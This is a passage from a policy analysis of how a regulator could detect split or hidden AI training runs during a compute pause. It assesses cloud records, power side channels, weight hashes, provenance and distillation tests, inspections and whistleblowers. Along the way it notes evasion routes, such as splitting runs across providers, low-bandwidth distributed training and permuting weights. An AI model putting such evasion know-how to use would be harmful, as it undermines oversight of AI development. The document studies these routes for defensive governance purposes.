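Jobs A, B and C add up to 9 × 10^25, just under the limit. Job D exchanged data with C, so the provider includes it, which brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26 and puts it over the limit. Job E ran at the same time as C and D but exchanged nothing with them, so the provider doesn't add it to their total. If job F also used slow connections between its machines, the provider would have dropped it at the sorting stage.

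In practice, the inspector would have come months earlier, because job A alone ran at almost six times the speed level. As written, the speed test has no minimum duration. It would flag any customer who used more than about 1,000 H100s at once, including one who only ran a popular chatbot.

### How far can a regulator rely on this method?

Seferis and Fist argue that a customer can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the operations that training needs. Dividing the job doesn't change the total number of those operations or their combined speed. This reasoning is sound, but they didn't test the method on real workloads, and they acknowledge that the public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training.

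*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) goes too far in objecting that the defence fails if customers can pass off training as other work, because the operations would still count towards the customer's total. But if providers couldn't tell the two apart, inspectors would have to investigate every large customer.

The method is weaker against runs on several clusters at once. Seferis and Fist relied on experiments from 2023 and 2024, including DiLoCo, with four servers and models of up to a billion parameters. They expected even a thousandfold reduction in communication to leave noticeable traffic. They would set the data level at the size of the model times the number of updates, lowered by a few orders of magnitude. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 4 bytes per parameter, the starting figure is

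671 billion × 4 bytes × 235,000 steps = 6.3 × 10^17 bytes

A level a thousand times lower would be 630 terabytes. The methods behind Covenant-72B cut uploads about 4,400-fold, which would reduce the traffic to roughly 140 terabytes, below that level. The provider could lower the level further, but then more ordinary backups and file transfers would cross it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) also argues that authorities would be unlikely to find such runs by watching internet traffic. It estimates that a run above 10^25 FLOP could be done with less than 40 megabits per second at each small site, and most internet traffic is encrypted.

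The provider also adds up jobs for each customer separately, so one company's five subsidiaries count as five customers unless the identity checks reach the parent company. Even perfect checks wouldn't link two unrelated companies that pass model weights between them. A developer with its own data centre has no provider, so a regulator would have to collect the same records from the developer directly.

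The speed test would also work badly in a pause. To keep a developer from reaching 10^24 FLOP within three years, the level would have to be set at about 11 H100s. For a ten-year pause it would have to be three H100s, and inspectors would have to investigate a great many small laboratories. A pause would have to rely instead on adding up compute, which means keeping records for as long as the pause lasts.

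### Recognizing training from its power use

A regulator could reduce the number of investigations by measuring what the chips are doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the electricity use of one Nvidia H200 chip in 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier distinguished training a model from running one and from other computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Parameter updates during training were particularly easy to recognize.

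*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tries something similar for a whole data centre. Its detector found at least 95 percent of training runs in 43 of 46 test conditions, even though the operator was trying to hide them. In one setting, hiding a run took 53 to 184 percent more training samples to reach the same loss.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a different approach that might suit a class authorization. Inspectors with temporary access to the hardware record the electrical signatures of permitted work, and later investigate anything that departs from them. All these methods can expose training that an operator describes as something else, but they can't link two openly declared runs, because a permitted piece of a large run looks like any other training.

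### Checking what developers report

Heim and three co-authors examine how the EU could check compute figures in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a report for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. They distinguish developers who underreport compute from those who don't report a run at all.

A regulator can check a reported figure by comparing the two standard estimates of training compute, and perhaps a third based on electricity use. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and the report gives a gap of more than tenfold as an example of an implausible difference. That tolerance is far too loose for a ban. The figures also come from the developer, who could falsify all of them consistently. A developer who split a run wouldn't need to falsify anything, since an accurate report on each piece would pass the check.

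Cloud providers could supply independent figures, but these would give only an upper bound on the amount of training. Heim and co-authors point out that about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe and that some cloud providers are part of the same company as the developer. They also think a developer might escape detection by splitting a run across several providers, which is why Seferis and Fist want providers to share their records.

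A regulator could look for unreported runs by requiring cloud providers to identify large customers and their owners, and by mapping large clusters using public reports, chip sales and satellite images. These measures would help find an undeclared teacher model, since training one takes a lot of hardware, but they would do little about small permitted runs.

Heim and co-authors also suggest estimating a model's training compute from its test results. If a model supposedly trained with 10^23 FLOP performed like one trained with 10^25, an authority would have good reason to ask how. But distillation and better data can improve performance by as much, so the result would justify little more than a request for records.

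### Declared lineage and checkpoints

An authority could ask developers to file a hash of the weights at the beginning and end of every run. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice two files have the same hash only if they are identical. If the final hash of one run matched the starting hash of another, the authority could link the two runs without seeing either model, even if different companies had done the training.

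Changing a single parameter changes the hash, so this system works only for developers who file honestly. Checkpoints are harder to fake because an inspector can load one, repeat a stretch of the declared training and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Scher and Thiergart describe partial re-running of this kind in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which they admit would be hard to arrange.

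### Testing whether one model derives from another

If a developer denies that two models are related, an authority can compare their weights. The units in each layer of a network start with random values, so their order is arbitrary, and unit 500 in one model has no reason to resemble unit 500 in an independently trained model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that pairs the units of two models so that the pairs are as similar as possible, then checks whether the units are in the same order in both. The test gives a p-value, the probability that independent models would match at least as well by chance.

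The test covered all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama 2 design and found all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5 percent of Llama 2's original training budget. Measured that way, the modification exceeded the one-third limit in the European guidelines, and the test still worked.

Rearranging a model's units can defeat this version of the test. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed another version that lines up the units before comparing them and also works for models of different designs. It still detected related models after the researchers retrained entire layers from scratch, but it doesn't give an exact p-value.

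These tests detect any common origin, which is the main difficulty for a rule that adds up training across runs. Two companies that separately fine-tune the same open model produce related models, although neither continued the other's work. The tests also can't measure how much computing each company added.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, offer a possible way to tell a continuation from a separate fine-tune. A language model remembers recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. If a developer kept the order of its training data, an authority can calculate

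score = rank correlation between log p(xᵢ) and tᵢ

where p(xᵢ) is the probability that the suspected model gives to example i, and tᵢ is the example's position in the original run. The score should be close to zero for an independent model and positive for a descendant. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned models, whose base models had 1 to 12 billion parameters, the p-value was at most about 10^−8 in all but six cases.

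If the authority kept a record of the order in which each run during the pause used its training data, it could test for traces of a particular fine-tune instead of the shared open model. This might have settled whether Birch continued Alder's model or started again from the original. But the published tests were for traces of the base model's training, which is much longer, and a short fine-tune may leave too faint a trace.

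Kuditipudi and colleagues need training records and the ability to query the suspected model, but not its weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, need neither weights nor training records. They give two models the same random prompts and count how often both choose the same next token. If the suspected model agrees with its supposed parent significantly more often than with any unrelated control model, they conclude that it derives from the parent.

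The method was tested on more than 600 models, none larger than 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95 percent of the links it reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the links that existed. These results depended heavily on the choice of controls, because two medical models, for example, may agree simply because both know the same subject. With only four randomly chosen controls on the more varied set of models, fewer than 10 percent of the reported links were real.

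Other studies are less encouraging. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) warns that long further training or removing whole parts of a network can change the weights enough to weaken weight-based tests. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) argues that existing methods for tracing a model's lineage can fail in many cases. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies models by the internal pattern that makes them refuse harmful requests. The method identified 76 derived models with high accuracy, and the pattern survived fine-tuning and merging, but training that removes the refusals can damage the pattern.

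The evidence is good enough to justify using these tests in an investigation, particularly when the authority has both sets of weights. Most published results come from small models whose developers weren't trying to hide anything, so a negative result shouldn't clear a determined evader.

### Finding a student's teacher

Distillation passes no weights from teacher to student, and Zhu and colleagues count such models as independent, so a regulator needs different tests to link them. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) tries to pick the teacher from a list of candidates using only the student's weights. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) examines whether a model was trained on another model's answers.

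The teacher's owner can help by adding a watermark, a slight statistical pattern in the teacher's choice of words. Students pick up this pattern in training. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tested this on students with 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters. With a 5 percent risk of wrongly flagging a model, the method detected 96 to 100 percent of students, depending on the teacher. With a 0.1 percent risk, it detected 45 percent, compared with 1.3 percent for an older method.

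A rule could require every model above a certain size to carry a watermark. This would reveal students of a lawful commercial teacher, but not students of a secret one, whose owner would be unlikely to add a watermark. The rule would also come too late for open models that people have already downloaded.

### Inspectors and training records

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors who approve a run above 10^22 FLOP have access to its code and data. They would see whether the code loads existing weights, and they could ask where any model-written training data came from. They could also use the list of approved techniques to spot new algorithms, which would suggest that somebody had broken the research ban. As drafted, the list does little to help them detect run-splitting, because resuming from a checkpoint is standard practice and would surely be on it. The authority could approve that technique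 only if the developer identifies the run that produced the checkpoint.

Inspectors can also audit how a data centre has used its chips. Scher and Thiergart propose that data centres keep a register of all chip activity, let inspectors verify it and then show that the unaccounted chip-hours are too few for a violation. Even a fairly small gap in the records matters. If a site with 1,000 H100s can account for 97 percent of a 30-day month, the other 3 percent is 21,600 chip-hours, enough for 7.7 × 10^22 FLOP at full speed. The same gap every month for a year would allow more than 9 × 10^23 FLOP, almost the draft's prohibition level.

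The draft also allows American and Chinese auditors to work inside organizations whose activities are hard to tell from banned research, and to interview their researchers. These auditors could learn that several small projects share a purpose, which neither chip records nor weights would show.

### Whistleblowers and challenge inspections

People who worked on a divided run may know about the common plan, the hidden teacher or the company behind a front company. The MIRI draft protects employees, contractors and suppliers who report violations, cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them, and obliges member states to offer them asylum. If each person involved had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be

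1 − 0.99^n

If each person independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting a secret project, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent for 100 people and 95 percent for 300. The 1 percent is only an illustration, and colleagues who share a loyalty or a fear don't decide independently. Still, large secret projects are riskier for their organizers than small ones. MIRI expects a secret frontier run on unregistered hardware to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. But a small team could run a chain of fine-tunes on one lawful cluster, and without a rule that adds the runs together, its members would have no violation to report.

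After a credible report, the coalition can order a challenge inspection. The host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Inspectors might find weights, schedules or messages that connect one site to others. But the draft allows at most 20 such inspections a year in each country, so the coalition would need good information about where to look.

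A challenge inspection also requires consensus in the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Challenge inspections are therefore weakest in the two countries with the most frontier developers, though both governments would still have their intelligence services.

### What each method can reveal

| Method | Can reveal | Misses |
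|---|---|---|
| Cloud records | One customer's successive or connected jobs | Unrelated customers who share weights |
| Power measurements | Training declared as other work | Links between declared runs |
| Comparing compute estimates | A badly misreported run | Accurately reported pieces |
| Hashes of weights | Honestly declared chains | Altered or undeclared weights |
| Weight and output tests | Fine-tune chains, across companies or countries | Distillation, amount of computing |
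| Watermarks | Students of a marked teacher | Students of old or secret teachers |
| Inspectors and chip records | Inherited weights, unexplained chip time | Unmonitored small clusters |
| Whistleblowers | Common plans, front companies | Small loyal teams |

These methods reveal little about heavier use of a finished model, which involves no training. Chip records would show the computing, but they would look the same for a busy chatbot.

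### How many lawful users would face false alarms?

The table shows how many false alarms some of these checks might cause if developers carried out 10,000 lawful training or computing jobs a year, each producing or using a different model. The estimate for power measurements rests on the assumption that the 3 percent error rate applies equally to lawful jobs.

| Check | Comparisons | Chance of a false alarm | False alarms |
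|---|---|---|---|
| Power measurement of each job | 10,000 | 3 percent | 300 |
| One teacher's watermark, lenient test | 10,000 | 5 percent | 500 |
| One teacher's watermark, strict test | 10,000 | 0.1 percent | 10 |
| Weights of every pair of models | 50 million | 0.1 percent | 50,000 |
| Weights of every pair of models | 50 million | 10^−8 | 0.5 |

Comparing every model with every other would be quite practical with a very strict significance level, but an ordinary one would produce too many false matches to be useful. Kuditipudi and colleagues report p-values small enough to meet the strict level. Fine-tunes of the same open model would still produce a huge number of genuine matches, so the authority would have to remove those before looking for chains.

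If another 100 jobs were hidden training, power measurements with the same error rate would flag about 97 of them along with the 300 lawful ones, so about three out of four alarms would be false. Longer measurements could reduce that share, unless the classifier misjudged the same jobs every time.

The burden depends mostly on how the authority responds to an alarm. Three hundred requests for a training record, at two hours each, would take users 600 hours a year. Sending two foreign inspectors to 300 hospitals and universities would be far worse. Seferis and Fist consider unnecessary inspections acceptable because only a few companies can afford frontier training, but that reasoning doesn't apply to the much lower limits of a pause. An authority should ask for records first and visit only if the answer is missing or implausible.

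### A class without reports

Many of these methods need records, but the MIRI draft requires no reports on runs below 10^22 FLOP. Article VII could partly fill the gap inside monitored facilities, because it lets the authority require operators to declare what their chips are doing. Nobody has to keep records of runs on clusters of up to sixteen H100s, so even a perfect rule for adding those runs together would depend on whistleblowers and on whatever models developers chose to publish.

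Seferis and Fist's screening level is a hundredth of the legal limit. For a limit of 10^24, the same ratio gives a screening level of 10^22, which is where reporting begins in the draft. For the limit of 10^22, it gives 10^20, which a student with a single H100 would reach in a little over a day.

Setting the registration threshold at a tenth of the limit would be less burdensome. Developers could register a model once its total training since the start of the pause passed 10^21 FLOP, or about 12 days on one H100. They would file their name, the amount of computing and the hashes of the starting and final weights, and they wouldn't have to wait for approval. The hospital with the weekly updates would file after its fourth update and could report the rest automatically.

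A dishonest developer could still leave a model out or understate its total. But that would break a plain duty to report, and the authority could punish it without proving why the developer had divided the training.
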